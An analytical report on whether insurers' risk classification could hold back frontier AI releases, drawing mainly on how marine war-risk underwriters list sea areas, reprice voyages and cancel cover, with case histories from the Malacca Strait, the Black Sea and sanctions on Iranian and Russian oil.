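# Insurance risk classification as a control on frontier AI deployment

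## Marine cover, liability cover and the meaning of risk classification

Insurance risk classification means sorting insured parties or activities into groups that get different prices, different conditions or no cover. Car insurers sort drivers by age and record. Marine underwriters in London sort sea areas by the danger of attack. This sorting is commercial, but it can work rather like regulation. If a shipowner cannot get cover for a voyage, or can get it only at a price that leaves no profit, the voyage may not happen even though no law forbids it. Gating means making an activity impracticable by refusing to cover it, or through the price or conditions of cover.

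Writers on AI policy have begun to ask whether insurers could hold back risky releases of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, by the same means. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research institute in Washington, published a strong form of the idea in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), which argues that for many businesses, perhaps most, an activity that nobody will insure is effectively prohibited. The paper deals more with companies that use AI than with the few that train frontier models. The marine record behind the analogy is also in dispute, especially over the near-halt of traffic through the Strait of Hormuz in 2026.

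The two cases also differ in what the insurance covers. War cover on a ship's hull is first-party insurance, which mostly protects the owner's property against attack by others. An AI developer's liability cover is third-party insurance for harm its product does to other people. A war underwriter therefore has to judge a place and the attackers there, while an AI liability underwriter has to judge the customer's product.

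### Premiums, limits and reinsurance

Suppose a hundred people each own a warehouse, and each warehouse has a one in a hundred chance of a fire in any year. A fire does $500,000 of damage. An insurer offers each owner a policy with a deductible of $20,000, which is the part of a loss the owner bears before the insurer pays anything, and a limit of $400,000, which is the most the insurer will pay. After a fire, the owner bears the first $20,000, the insurer pays the next $400,000, and the owner bears the remaining $80,000. The insurer expects to pay an average of $4,000 per policy per year, a hundredth of $400,000, and charges a premium (the price of the cover) of $5,500. If the policy has an exclusion for floods, which is wording that removes that kind of loss from cover, the insurer pays nothing when a warehouse floods.

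The margin above expected cost, here $1,500, has to provide for expenses, bad years and error in the estimate itself as well as profit, according to *On Risk Classification* (2011), a monograph from the American Academy of Actuaries, a US professional body for the people who calculate insurance prices. In an average year one warehouse burns, and the insurer collects $550,000 in premiums and pays $400,000 in claims. In a year with three fires it owes $1.2 million. It can pass some of that on through reinsurance, which is insurance that insurers buy for their own losses. For a fee, a reinsurer might agree to pay the part of a year's total claims above $1 million, here $200,000. The hundred owners could instead form a mutual, an insurer that its policyholders own. They would keep the surplus from a good year but pay in more after a bad one.

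Insurers add larger margins when they know little about a risk. When American insurers first sold long-term care cover, they had to estimate claims from nursing-home records and from Medicare, the public health insurance for older people. Neither matched the new product well, so the actuaries judged it necessary to add a significant margin to the price. Catastrophe cover also needs a large margin because, although the expected cost may be low, a single windstorm can damage many insured buildings on the same day.

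### The three covers of a merchant ship

Hull and machinery insurance pays the owner for physical damage to the ship, up to an agreed value. Commercial insurers sell it.

Protection and indemnity (P&I) insurance covers a shipowner's liability to others. The liabilities listed in *Protection and Indemnity (P&I) cover*, by the Norwegian insurer Gard, include lost cargo, pollution, death and injury among crew and passengers, wreck removal and collisions. The sellers are mostly P&I clubs, which are mutual insurers owned by shipowners. The Baltic Exchange explains that these clubs take on open-ended risks that traditional insurers are reluctant to carry. Twelve clubs form the International Group, which insures about 90% of the world's ocean-going tonnage, according to the American Club, one of its members.

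Gard's *Reinsurance arrangements for the 2026 policy year* (2025) sets out how the clubs layer their protection. A club pays the first $10 million of a claim itself, and the group's clubs share the next $90 million through a pool. Above $100 million the group's reinsurance begins, in three layers that reach $2.35 billion, with another $1 billion on top for the worst case. If an oil spill cost $300 million, the owner's club would pay $10 million, the pool $90 million and the reinsurance programme $200 million. Hydra, the group's captive (an insurance company owned by those it insures), may bear part of that $200 million.

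Most standard hull and P&I policies exclude war, according to *War*, a page from the P&I club West. *Clause 23*, which the Nordic marine insurers' association Cefor publishes with a commentary, excludes losses from war, civil war, capture, seizure, and leftover mines and torpedoes from hull cover. It keeps piracy under the hull policy, though most insurers and owners now move it to the war policy.

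War risk insurance fills this gap in cover. The London P&I Club's *War Risks* (Madhu and Cox, 2022) describes cover for damage to the ship and for war-related liabilities, such as injury and pollution claims, up to $500 million. It explains that owners usually buy war liability cover through their hull insurer or a specialist, and that the clubs of the International Group provide up to another $500 million above it. War cover is therefore partly third-party cover too. Ordinary P&I is the closest marine equivalent of an AI developer's liability policy.

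A shipowner pays for war cover in two parts. The annual premium covers worldwide trading outside the dangerous areas. The Lloyd's Market Association (2026), which represents the underwriting firms in the Lloyd's of London insurance market, calculated that covering an average family car at the peacetime rate would cost less than £1 a year. The owner pays an additional premium to enter a listed area, which is a sea area that the London market's Joint War Committee names as needing special terms. This premium is a percentage of the ship's value and usually covers seven days. Brokers quoted 0.15% to 0.2% for the Persian Gulf just before the American and Israeli strikes on Iran in 2026 and around 1% just after them, according to Argus Media's *War risk insurance and AWRP* (2026). For a ship worth $100 million, the additional premium would have risen from at most $200,000 to about $1 million.

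The voyage in *Herculito Maritime Ltd v Gunvor International BV*, decided by the UK Supreme Court in 2024, shows how annual and additional cover work together. The tanker Polar left St Petersburg for Singapore in 2010 with about 69,500 tonnes of fuel oil. The owner held ordinary annual hull and war insurance. For the passage through the listed areas, including the Gulf of Aden, the owner paid an additional premium that extended this cover for up to 14 days, and bought a separate kidnap and ransom policy with a limit of $5 million. The charterer, which had hired the ship, had agreed to pay the extra premiums up to $40,000. Somali pirates seized the Polar on 30 October and held it for ten months. The ransom was $7.7 million, well above the ransom policy's limit.

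### What a risk class is, and how it differs from a ban

The American Academy of Actuaries defines a risk class as a set of risks that an insurer groups together because it knows or believes that their chances of loss are substantially similar. The insurer assigns each risk to a class by its risk characteristics, which are observable qualities that help it estimate those chances. In collision insurance, how solidly a car is built is a risk characteristic, but the colour of its upholstery is not. Insurers usually identify these characteristics from past claims, but they also use judgment where claims data are limited.

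A good risk characteristic is hard to dispute or fake. The Actuarial Standards Board's *Risk Classification*, a draft revision of the US professional standard, notes that "blindness" may be too loose, while "vision corrected to no better than 20/100" rests on a fact that an insurer can check. Using a few broad classes gives an insurer more claims data for each class, but it also groups unlike risks together and invites adverse selection, in which those who know they are riskiest tend to buy the most cover. Some American life insurers had this problem when they kept charging smokers and non-smokers the same rate after most of their competitors had cut the price for non-smokers.

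The Joint War Committee's listed areas are a coarse classification, based mainly on where the ship is going. The committee sets the areas "for business reasons", in the words of the Lloyd's Market Association, and plays no part in pricing. The consequences of listing are contractual. The owner of a ship bound for a listed area has to notify the underwriters, who then negotiate a price with the owner's broker. Underwriters apply *JWC Listed Areas* (2026) to each contract by "specific negotiation", so two underwriters can offer different terms for the same voyage. An owner who pays the agreed price may make the voyage.

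A shipowner cannot get around a legal ban by paying a premium. In April 2026 the US Treasury announced that Americans, and the foreign companies they own or control, may not pay Iran for safe passage through the Strait of Hormuz. Anyone who breaks that rule can be penalised by the government, whereas a shipowner who ignores the London list risks only the ship's insurance cover.

Governments can also block trade by cutting off insurance that ports require. In 2012 the United States and its European allies used sanctions to deny P&I insurance to tankers carrying Iranian crude. Nearly all major oil ports require that insurance, so the tankers could not unload, and Iran's exports plummeted. The episode supports CSIS's point that trade depends heavily on cover, but it is weak evidence about what insurers would do on their own, because governments imposed the ban and insurers had not reclassified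 Iranian oil as a higher risk.

### What it means to deploy a frontier model

A marine underwriter can identify the voyage being insured. The equivalent event for AI is harder to identify, because a frontier developer (a company that trains the most capable general-purpose models) can use one model in several ways, often at once.

Public release makes the model available to anyone, typically as a chat application. Some developers also publish the model's weights, the numbers that training produced, so that people can run copies on their own machines. The developer cannot recall those copies. When access is through a programming interface, the model stays on servers the developer controls, while outside programmers send it requests and build products on the answers. The developer can cut off a user but may know little about what a given product does. Business customers, such as banks and hospitals,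 use the model in their own operations under a contract. The person harmed may then be an account holder or patient who has never dealt with the developer. The developer's own staff can also use the model to write code or run research, possibly long before any release. This use involves no contract with an outside customer.

The policies that developers hold against lawsuits mostly predate these uses. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) reviews these policies; Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a specialist AI insurer, and so has a commercial interest in the subject. A general liability policy might pay if an AI agent built into a physical product injured someone, and a cyber policy might occasionally pay if a badly built agent opened a security hole. Few policies named AI when Trout wrote, so much of the protection was silent cover, meaning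 that the policy neither named nor excluded the risk and the insurer had not priced it. Insurers have since been seeking approval for AI exclusions.

Liability policies also tend to have two limits, one for each claim and a higher one for the whole policy period. Trout gives the example of a technology company with a per-claim limit of $5 million that suffers a data breach affecting 100,000 customers. If those customers file 50 lawsuits, the insurer owes at most $5 million, because all the suits arise from one error.

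### Four conditions for gating

A risk classification can control whether an activity goes ahead only if the activity depends on cover. It usually does so because someone who can refuse the operator asks for proof of insurance, as a port does with a tanker and business customers routinely do with their suppliers. Trout describes general liability and cyber policies as practically a prerequisite for AI developers that want to sell to large companies. An operator that nobody asks for proof can go ahead uninsured and bear any losses itself.

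Substitutes for the cover must also be scarce. An operator that one insurer turns away may find another, set up a captive insurer, rely on its own assets or turn to a government. Shared reinsurance narrows the choice, since competing insurers may depend on the same reinsurers. For instance, because of the war in Ukraine, the reinsurers behind the International Group's extra war cover have insisted on excluding ships that trade in the affected waters. The group has had to buy separate, limited cover for those ships, so the reinsurers' decision affects shipowners who have no contract with them.

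Insurers must also be able to see the risk and reclassify quickly. Ordinary policies fix their terms for a year, which is too long in a war. Marine war policies therefore contain a notice-of-cancellation clause, which lets the insurer end or reprice cover after a few days' warning. The Lloyd's Market Association credits that clause with keeping peacetime premiums so low. *Notice of Cancellation in respect of non-mutual War Risk Business* (Mertens, 2026) is an example from the club West P&I. West's reinsurers had given notice on war liabilities in Iran and the Gulf, and West passed the exclusion on with effect from 72 hours after the start of 1 March. The notice covered charterers and others on fixed-premium terms but did not affect owners' mutual P&I cover. The American Academy of Actuaries warns that where a policy's terms prevent reclassification, risks that began alike become different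 within one class. Raising the price for all of them can then drive out the safer ones, which forces the price up again.

The last condition is that the operator must be able to get better terms by lowering the risk. The actuaries' example is a house in a hurricane zone. Its location puts it in an expensive class, but a specially designed roof can significantly reduce the chance of severe wind damage, and an insurer that adds the roof to its risk characteristics can move the house to a better class. Other tools of this kind include deductibles, inspections and cover that lapses if the customer drops an agreed precaution. An insurer can stop an activity without these tools by refusing cover outright, but conditional cover works only if the operator can meet the condition and the insurer has reason to think that meeting it makes a loss less likely or less severe.

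## How war-risk underwriters list a sea area and reprice voyages

The annual premium for war cover outside the listed areas is low. In 2005 the London P&I Club put the annual rate for war damage to cruise ships, which it considered unusually risky and did not insure, at about 0.05% of the ship's value, or about $50,000 for a ship worth $100 million. The additional premium for a single week in a listed area can be many times that amount.

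### The committee and its list

The Joint War Committee consists of underwriters from Lloyd's syndicates and from London market insurance companies outside Lloyd's. It usually meets quarterly, according to the Lloyd's Market Association, but met more often after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. The security firm Herminius advises it on threats. In 2005 its adviser was Aegis Defence Services, which compared ports and coasts with a benchmark for enhanced risk. Insurance Journal (2005) reported that Aegis updated its assessments daily and looked mainly to the future, using past trends only where they seemed relevant. The committee could therefore list a place before anyone had attacked a ship there.

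The committee took the same forward-looking approach in 2026. Soon after the war with Iran began, it added the Gulf countries that had American bases because, the Lloyd's Market Association explains, Iran now considered them targets. In July the Houthis, an armed movement that controls part of Yemen, announced an embargo of Saudi ports. The committee then moved the edge of its Red Sea area northwards and, in the same Joint War Committee circular, took Pakistan off the list.

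The list does not bind underwriters. *Marine Insurance*, a legal textbook, notes that insurers are generally free to refuse war cover or charge a high price for it, however useful the cover is to trade. The list takes effect through the wording of each policy. The Swedish Club, a marine mutual insurer, reprints the standard clause in its *List of Areas of Perceived Enhanced Risk* (2026). The clause bars the ship from entering or heading for listed waters unless the underwriters agree terms. The committee's revisions to the list change an existing policy only after the underwriters have given the owner seven days' notice. An underwriter who disagrees with a revision can decline to send the notice.

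Most underwriters have practical reasons to give notice when the list changes. Several underwriters often share one policy, and under the standard wording the leading underwriter gives notice for all of them, which is simpler if they use the same list. Reinsurance contracts can contain the same clause, so a reinsurer can change the listed areas for an insurer just as the insurer can for a shipowner. An insurer that kept the old list might then have to pay for a loss in newly listed waters without reinsurance. The list also gives underwriters a shared assessment of the danger. Marine Link's *London Marine Insurance Market Widens Risk Zone in Middle East* (2026) describes it as closely watched and an influence on premiums.

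### From notification to a price

A shipowner sending a vessel into a listed area usually notifies the insurer 48 to 72 hours ahead, according to PropertyCasualty360's *What is War Risk Coverage* (2026). The trade paper Insurance Day reports that quotes for the additional premium can change daily or even hourly.

Under the standard clause, an owner who forgets to notify underwriters keeps cover if it reports the visit as soon as practicable and agrees to their terms. The Swedish Club does not allow this for Russia, Iran, Syria, Venezuela and the listed part of the Black Sea, where the owner must have the club's agreement before the ship arrives. The committee's list does not distinguish these areas from the others, so the club has in effect created a stricter class within it.

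### Notices of cancellation

Because the parties negotiate a price for each voyage, underwriters can immediately raise the rate for an area already on the list. To add an area to a policy in force, they must give notice of cancellation. The standard period is seven days, or 72 hours if the circumstances involve China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom or the United States. The period starts one working day after midnight on the day of issue, which gives the broker time to inform the owner and any bank with a mortgage on the ship. When the notice expires, cover resumes automatically with the new area listed, and an owner who has not objected in writing is taken to have agreed. If a ship is still in a newly listed country's waters at that point, the insurer will not pay for later losses there until the owner has agreed terms.

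A new listing can take about two weeks to take effect in a policy. The committee published a revision on 29 July 2026, and the Swedish Club gave notice on 31 July, in *War Risk Insurance 2026* (2026), that it would apply from 13 August. TT Club's *Listed Area* (2026) gives 30 September as the date when the committee's next revision, on 16 September, took effect for members of the club, a transport insurer.

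Insurers can also cancel the war cover as a whole. The Swedish Club's *Club Clauses for War Risk Insurance 2026* (2026) allows either side to do so on seven days' notice, and commits the insurer to reinstating the cover if both sides agree a new premium or new conditions before the notice runs out. Owners call this a buy-back, because they pay again for protection that their annual premium had included. The International Union of Marine Insurance, a trade body, stressed during the Gulf crisis that such a notice "does not, necessarily, end the cover", the trade publication Global Reinsurance reported. But the insurer has no duty to offer new terms that the owner can afford.

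War liability cover has its own notices. The Lloyd's Market Association's *JLC Red Sea Notice* (2026) introduced one in August for vessels in the Red Sea region. It came from a separate committee for liability underwriters, who may use it as they see fit. An owner may therefore have to renegotiate two covers for the same voyage, perhaps with different insurers.

Reinsurers often determine how quickly insurers change their war-risk cover. They take on parts of the risk from many insurers, so a crowded anchorage can expose them to claims on many ships with unconnected owners. *What Role Did Marine Insurers Play in Halting Hormuz Traffic?*, by the maritime intelligence company Windward, suggests that reinsurers in March 2026 were probably concerned, among other things, about hundreds of ships gathering in one place. When a reinsurer gives notice that it is withdrawing cover, the insurer must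 either keep the whole risk or give notice to its own policyholders. That month the club NorthStandard cancelled some war liability cover after its reinsurers gave notice, while Skuld cancelled some cover because it expected reinsurers to withdraw, according to Argus Media's *Skuld, NorthStandard cancel some Mideast cover* (2026).

The Swedish Club's war cover ends automatically, without notice, if two of the five named powers go to war with each other, whether or not anyone declares it. The policy also excludes losses arising from the outbreak. This five-powers clause grew out of the late 1940s, when British and American underwriters announced that they would stop selling war cover if another major war began. Such a war could produce more claims than the whole industry could pay, and both governments kept legal powers to insure shipping themselves. The named powers have to be on opposite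 sides, so neither Russia's invasion of Ukraine nor the American strikes on Iran met the condition. But each conflict involved one of the five, which is enough to shorten the standard notice to 72 hours.

### The cost of one tanker voyage

In this example, a tanker worth $100 million loads two million barrels of crude oil in a listed area. The voyage earns $4 million in freight ($2 a barrel) in a normal market and $12 million when few owners are willing to send tankers. Fuel, crew and other voyage costs come to $2.5 million. These figures and the four premium rates below are assumptions, although the 1% rate is close to what brokers quoted Argus Media for the Gulf in early March 2026.

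| Rate | Additional premium | Share of $4 million freight | Share of $12 million freight | Chance of total loss if the whole premium pays claims | Chance of total loss if 60% of the premium pays claims |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.125% | $125,000 | 3% | 1% | 1 in 800 | 1 in 1,333 |
| 1% | $1 million | 25% | 8% | 1 in 100 | 1 in 167 |
| 3% | $3 million | 75% | 25% | 1 in 33 | 1 in 56 |
| 7.5% | $7.5 million | 188% | 63% | 1 in 13 | 1 in 22 |

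The implied chances come from the premium rates. If an insurer charged exactly what it expected to pay, and the only possible claim were for the loss of the whole ship, the premium rate would equal the probability of that loss during the period of cover, so a 1% rate would mean a 1% probability. The last column allows for the insurer's margin by counting only 60% of the premium as expected claims, which lowers the probability in this example to 0.6%.

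Allowing for partial damage further lowers the implied chance of a total loss, but raises the implied chance of a claim. If the average claim were a quarter of the ship's value, expected claims of 0.6% of that value would mean a 2.4% chance of a claim, or about 1 in 42. The table's figures are therefore upper limits on the underwriter's estimate of the chance of total loss, provided the underwriter expects at least to break even. They may still be far from the true chance, because early in a war there are few past voyages from which to estimate it.

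Whether a premium stops the voyage depends heavily on freight. In the normal market, the owner has $1.5 million left after voyage costs. A 1% premium leaves $500,000, and a 3% premium produces a loss of $1.5 million. With freight at $12 million, the owner can pay even the 7.5% premium and keep $2 million, more than the voyage would earn in peacetime without the premium. Global Reinsurance noted in March 2026 that surging freight rates might tempt some tanker owners to risk the Strait of Hormuz. The cargo's buyer may also agree to pay the premium, and the 7.5% rate adds only $3.75 per barrel.

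The real decision is harder than this arithmetic. A seven-day premium may run out while the ship waits for its cargo or for a safe time to leave, so the owner may have to pay again at whatever rate then applies. The hull premium also reflects only the risk to the ship, and an owner who believes there is a 1 in 33 chance of losing it may refuse to send a crew, however high the freight.

### The Malacca Strait, 2005 to 2006

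The committee listed the Malacca Strait, between Malaysia and the Indonesian island of Sumatra, in June 2005. Pirate attacks had resumed after a lull, and governments feared that terrorists might copy the pirates' methods. About 50,000 ships a year used the strait, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Three nations coordinate flights to spy on Malacca pirates*.

Shipowners and Asian governments challenged the listing at a meeting with the committee that August. They argued that Aegis had confused vulnerability with threat, because the strait was easy to attack but there had been no terrorist attack there in 13 years. The committee kept the listing and told owners to negotiate with their own underwriters, Insurance Journal reported.

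At least one insurer soon relaxed its terms. The London P&I Club had added the strait to its own list of additional premium areas in July (London P&I Club, 2005). From 1 September, its members no longer had to declare voyages that only passed through the strait or pay extra for them (*Additional Premium Areas*, 2005), though calls at ports there could still cost more. The committee kept the strait on its list for almost another year, so a ship could pass through a listed area without paying an additional premium.

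Other owners did pay, but estimates of how much differ widely. In March 2006 Joshua Ho of RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, cited estimates of about $5,000 a trip. At 0.005% of the value of a $100 million ship, this would have given few owners reason to take a longer route. The Christian Science Monitor's *Hard times for pirates in busy world waterway* later mentioned an extra premium of up to 1% of the cargo's value, which would be far more for most big ships. The two figures may refer to different kinds of policy.

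The listing had a clearer effect on the coastal states than on shipowners, although Indonesia, Malaysia and Singapore had already started coordinated naval patrols in 2004. Malaysia's deputy prime minister, Najib Razak, proposed joint air patrols in early June 2005, and the first flight took place on 13 September. RSIS's *Maritime Air Patrols* (2005) describes this pace as breathtaking and calls the listing "simply bad for business". When the three states met after the listing, Najib gave rising economic cost as the first reason to act, according to Oxford Business Group's *Piracy Premiums*. The states also complained that the committee had ignored their existing security work.

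Insurance was only one of the pressures on the three governments. A source quoted by The Christian Science Monitor said that American forces would come in if they did nothing, which many people in the region considered dangerous. Najib proposed the air patrols in the same month as the listing, so the listing probably did more to speed them up than to inspire them. It is hard to know how much the flights achieved. RSIS counted eight a week, when continuous coverage would have needed about 70.

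Recorded attacks and attempted attacks fell from 38 in 2004 to 18 in 2005, yet the committee renewed the strait's listing in January 2006. It removed the strait from the list that August, after Aegis had confirmed further progress, and said it was now satisfied that the security measures were long term (Insurance Journal, 2006). The Swedish Club lifted its own restriction from 7 August (*War Risk Insurance 2006*, 2006). A shipowner could not have secured the removal by running a safer ship, because the committee was judging the strait. The states that could make the strait safer were not the insurers' customers, but they had a reason to want the listing ended because their ports and trade bore part of its cost.

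### The Black Sea from 2022

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the committee had by 8 March listed the northern Black Sea, the inland waters of Ukraine and some inland waters in Russia and Belarus, according to Intelligent Insurer's *Lloyd's Joint War Committee lists northern half of Black Sea* (2022). The Sea of Azov was already on the list. Insurers also cancelled some war liability extensions for the region, according to Windward. By then several ships had suffered damage near Odesa, and the Lloyd's Market Association believed that 84 were stuck at berths in the region, where paying a higher premium could not have freed them.

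In July 2022 the United Nations and Turkey brokered a deal that reopened three Ukrainian ports to grain ships. Lloyd's maintains that owners would not have carried the cargo without insurance. Ascot, an insurer at Lloyd's, and the broker Marsh set up a facility for cargo and war insurance, and the Joint War Committee issued a policy wording for the grain corridor. Claims Journal's *Ascot, Marsh Insure Grain Ship from Ukraine's Black Sea Ports* (2022) announced cover for one vessel on 23 August. At least 27 ships had left under the deal by then, so the new facility cannot have enabled most of those voyages. Those ships may have had war cover from other insurers.

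Russia quit the Black Sea grain deal in July 2023. Ukraine opened its own corridor the next month, and a limited number of ships used it before a larger insurance scheme existed, according to a Financial Times report quoted by the farm policy writer Keith Good. The broker Miller was offering war cover for Ukrainian ports by September. Cohn and Saul (2023) reported in *Marsh, Lloyd's, Ukraine Launch War Risk Ship Insurance to Cut Grain Costs* that Ukraine, Marsh and insurers at Lloyd's launched Unity in November, which provided $50 million of hull war cover and another $50 million for liabilities.

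Unity changed the insurers' position by bringing in public money. According to Marsh McLennan, Marsh's parent company, two state-owned Ukrainian banks supported the scheme with standby letters of credit (promises to pay if agreed conditions arise), which the German bank DZ Bank confirmed. Global Trade Review's *Cheaper insurance pledged for Ukraine grain shipments* reported that Marsh's head of marine insurance said this structure would let underwriters charge less than in recent months. Marsh arranged the scheme, so its forecast is not independent evidence of what owners paid. Documentary Credit World's *Unity Insurance Facility Expanded to Support Ukraine Trade* (2024) reported that the partners extended Unity to all non-military cargo, including iron ore and steel, in March 2024.

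The invasion, the blockade and the listing came so close together that a fall in traffic cannot show how many voyages the insurers prevented. The recovery is more informative, because it began while the waters were still listed. Grain ships returned after the 2022 agreement on safe passage, and some used Ukraine's corridor in 2023 before Unity began. Cheaper cover may well have persuaded more owners to join them. The trade has continued without the committee removing the area from its list, and in September 2026 the committee extended the listing to the whole Black Sea, except the territorial waters of countries other than Russia and Ukraine.

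## Why ships need insurance to trade, and how some sail without it

Some grain ships reached Ukraine's ports while the surrounding waters were on the Joint War Committee's list. An owner without war cover could physically have made the same voyage. An insurer's refusal stops a ship only if someone else, such as a lender or a port, turns the uninsured ship away. These parties require different types of cover. Most legal requirements concern P&I cover, and a ship can meet them without war cover.

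### Who refuses an uninsured ship

A typical ship mortgage requires the owner to keep hull, war and P&I insurance on terms the bank accepts, and to assign the policies to the bank, which then has first claim on the payout if the ship sinks. It usually also forbids the owner to take the ship anywhere the insurance does not apply. An owner who does so is in default, and the bank can demand the whole loan back. Banks insist on these terms because many ships belong to companies that own nothing else. If such a company owes $60 million on a tanker and loses it uninsured, it has no assets left to repay the bank. The mortgage is the clearest contractual requirement to carry war cover, but it does not bind an owner who has paid off the ship.

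Charterers, who hire ships, care more about liability. Tanker charters commonly require the owner to keep the ship entered with a P&I club, and oil companies usually want $1 billion of pollution cover, the most that clubs in the International Group provide for oil spills. The war clauses in a charter mainly protect the owner. BIMCO, a shipowners' association, publishes the standard ones, CONWARTIME for time charters and VOYWAR for single voyages. Both let the owner refuse to enter a place where the owner or master reasonably judges that the ship may face war risks. They also let the owner obey the war underwriters' orders without breaking the charter. If the ship does go, the charterer generally repays the additional premium, as the Polar's charterer had agreed to do up to a limit. Losing war cover therefore gives an owner a good reason to refuse a voyage, but these clauses do not stop an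 owner who is willing to sail without it.

Cargo owners have their own policies. Under the common sale term CIF (cost, insurance and freight), the seller must buy basic cover for the goods, but has to add war cover only if the buyer asks and pays for it. Cargo insurers' standard terms call for a ship that a recognised classification society has approved as seaworthy, and insurers charge more for cargo on old ships. A trader who puts oil on a doubtful tanker may therefore pay more or lose cover on the cargo, but can still use the ship if willing to accept that.

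Three international conventions require most merchant ships to carry proof that someone can pay for the harm they cause. The flag state, where a ship is registered, and the states whose ports it visits enforce these requirements.

| Convention | Ships that need a certificate | Liability behind the certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Civil Liability Convention (1992) | Ships carrying more than 2,000 tons of oil in bulk as cargo | Pollution from a tanker's oil |
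| Bunkers Convention (2001) | Ships above 1,000 gross tonnage | Pollution from a ship's own fuel |
| Nairobi Wreck Removal Convention (2007) | Ships of 300 gross tonnage or more | Locating, marking and removing a wreck |

The owner's insurer first issues a "blue card", a statement that the cover is in force. A government, usually the flag state's, then issues a certificate based on this card. Governments that have joined a convention must keep their own ships from trading without the certificate, and must check that ships of any flag have cover when they enter or leave port. The victims of a spill can sue the insurer directly.

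All three conventions release the owner from liability for harm that results from an act of war, so the certificates do not depend on war cover. A ship can still satisfy a port inspector after its war policy lapses, but generally not without P&I cover. Owners can avoid using the clubs, because the law also accepts "other financial security", such as a bank guarantee, and lets governments decide which insurers are good enough. The checks also apply mainly at ports, and a coastal state has much weaker powers over a foreign tanker that only passes its shore.

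### Why the P&I clubs have few rivals

The International Group's clubs usually insure about 90% of ocean-going tonnage, though the share varies a little. Lloyd's List's *$750m pool deficit is spectre at renewal round feast* reports that at one renewal they issued blue cards for 85% of the world fleet by tonnage. The clubs cover a smaller share of small ships. The research institute of the Kyiv School of Economics, KSE (2025), found that 82.7% of tankers above 10,000 deadweight tons (a measure of carrying capacity) had International Group cover, but only 29.1% of smaller ones did. The owner of a small coastal tanker can thus find insurance outside the Group more easily than the owner of a ship that carries a million barrels.

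The clubs can offer the very high coverage limits that large ships need because all the ships in the group share the cost of the joint reinsurance, according to the broker Lockton's *P&I renewals*. One accident can raise the price for everyone. After a container ship brought down a bridge in Baltimore in 2024, the premium for the joint programme rose for every category of vessel, according to West P&I's *Group Reinsurance Rates 2025/26*.

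An insurer outside the group would have to seek similar limits, often from the same reinsurers, with far fewer ships across which to spread the cost. A club within the group cannot easily insure a ship the others consider unacceptable, because the clubs pool large claims and it would be risking their money as well as its own. The twelve clubs a shipowner can choose from all depend on one pool and one reinsurance programme, so a government that can forbid the programme's reinsurers to pay can affect ships far outside its jurisdiction.

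### Iranian oil in 2012

The European Union restricted insurance for Iranian oil shipments in 2012. That January, its members agreed to stop buying Iranian oil over the country's nuclear programme, with a transition period for existing contracts until 1 July. According to a circular from the International Group of P&I Clubs, the rules prohibited buying, transporting or importing Iranian crude, as well as related insurance and reinsurance. American sanctions worked mainly through payments at first. A law of December 2011 threatened to sanction foreign banks that handled Iran's oil money unless their country significantly reduced its purchases. In August 2012 Congress added penalties for insuring Iran's national oil and tanker companies.

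The insurance ban affected buyers that had not joined any embargo. According to the news report *Japan is asked to insure Iran oil* (2012), only 5% of the world's tankers could carry Iranian oil without losing cover. Japan had its own P&I club, but it belonged to the International Group and relied on the group's pool and reinsurance, in which European companies were indispensable.

The US Energy Information Administration estimated that Iran's exports of crude oil and condensate, a very light oil, fell from about 2.5 million barrels a day in 2011 to about 1.5 million in 2012. The European Union had bought roughly 600,000 barrels a day in 2011, so the loss of European customers would not account for the whole fall even if none of that oil had found another buyer. Much of the rest came from lower sales to Asia, where refiners had trouble insuring tankers and governments wanted purchases to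 fall so that the United States would exempt their banks from sanctions. The annual totals don't show how much of the fall in Asian sales was due to each of these causes.

Japan's case comes closest to isolating the effect of insurance. Japan already had an exemption from the American financial sanctions, so its refiners could pay for Iranian oil, and they had a seller and still wanted the oil. Yet gCaptain's *Japan dodges embargo loads supertanker* reports officials saying that imports from Iran would fall in July because refiners, when planning that month's cargoes in June, did not know whether state insurance would be ready. Doubt about insurance alone therefore seems to have delayed or prevented their cargoes. But the effect lasted weeks and came from a sudden ban with a known date, so it does not show how much oil the insurance ban kept off the market over the year.

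Later events fit this account. According to the United States Institute of Peace history *Iran and Japan Struggle Over Ties and Trade*, Japanese companies resumed business once internationally accepted insurance was available again, and Japan's imports of Iranian oil reached 275,000 barrels a day by June 2016, nearly three times the 2015 level. But the nuclear agreement had lifted restrictions on trade and payments at the same time, so insurance was not the only cause, and the increase doesn't show how large its effect was.

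### Japan's state guarantee

Japan replaced the missing cover with a state guarantee of up to $7.6 billion for each tanker bringing Iranian crude to Japan. The lower house passed the bill in June 2012, as Reuters reported in Business Insurance's *Japan lower house passes bill to insure Iran oil imports*, and the bill had become law by 20 June, days before the European ban took effect. The first tanker under the guarantee, the Ryuho Maru, was due to load about 1.7 million barrels at Kharg Island, Iran's main export terminal, around 20 July.

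According to earlier press reports summarised by NS Insurance, Japan's P&I club would probably pay the first $8 million of a claim and the government would pay the rest. At that time, $8 million was also the most a club paid on a claim before the International Group's pool contributed. The state would thus replace the pool and the reinsurers, while the club would still issue policies and handle claims. According to the same reports, 16 tankers were expected in the first year, each paying 20 to 30 million yen ($250,300 to $375,400). The government would have collected $4 million to $6 million a year and could have owed $7.6 billion for a single accident.

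Few private insurers could have made that promise, but the Japanese government had several advantages. It already knew the ships, which belonged to established owners. Japanese law required shipping companies to hold liability insurance, and the government could decide that its own guarantee met the requirement. It also controlled the ports where the oil would arrive, whereas a guarantor without a port would have had to persuade another government to accept its guarantee.

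Other buyers also found ways around the ban. India allowed its state insurers to offer limited cover, and Indian and Chinese refiners took oil that Iran delivered in its own tankers, with Iranian insurance. Japan's state guarantee had filled the gap left by the European Union's insurance ban. When the EU prepared to suspend that ban for six months in January 2014, Japanese buyers planned to go back to private insurers, Insurance Journal reported. The United States used public money for a different purpose in 2026, when it set up a reinsurance scheme for ships in the Gulf.

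### The price cap on Russian oil

Western governments tried a more selective version of the method on Russia. In December 2022 the European Union banned seaborne imports of Russian crude and, with the G7, capped the price of Russian oil sold elsewhere. Western companies could ship, insure or finance a cargo only if it sold at or below the cap. The aim was to keep the oil flowing while reducing Russia's income (FleetLeaks, *Russia's 'Shadow Fleet' Grows to 600 Vessels, EU Reports*, 2026). The cap on crude started at $60 a barrel. The EU and Britain lowered theirs to $47.60 in September 2025, while the United States kept its cap at $60.

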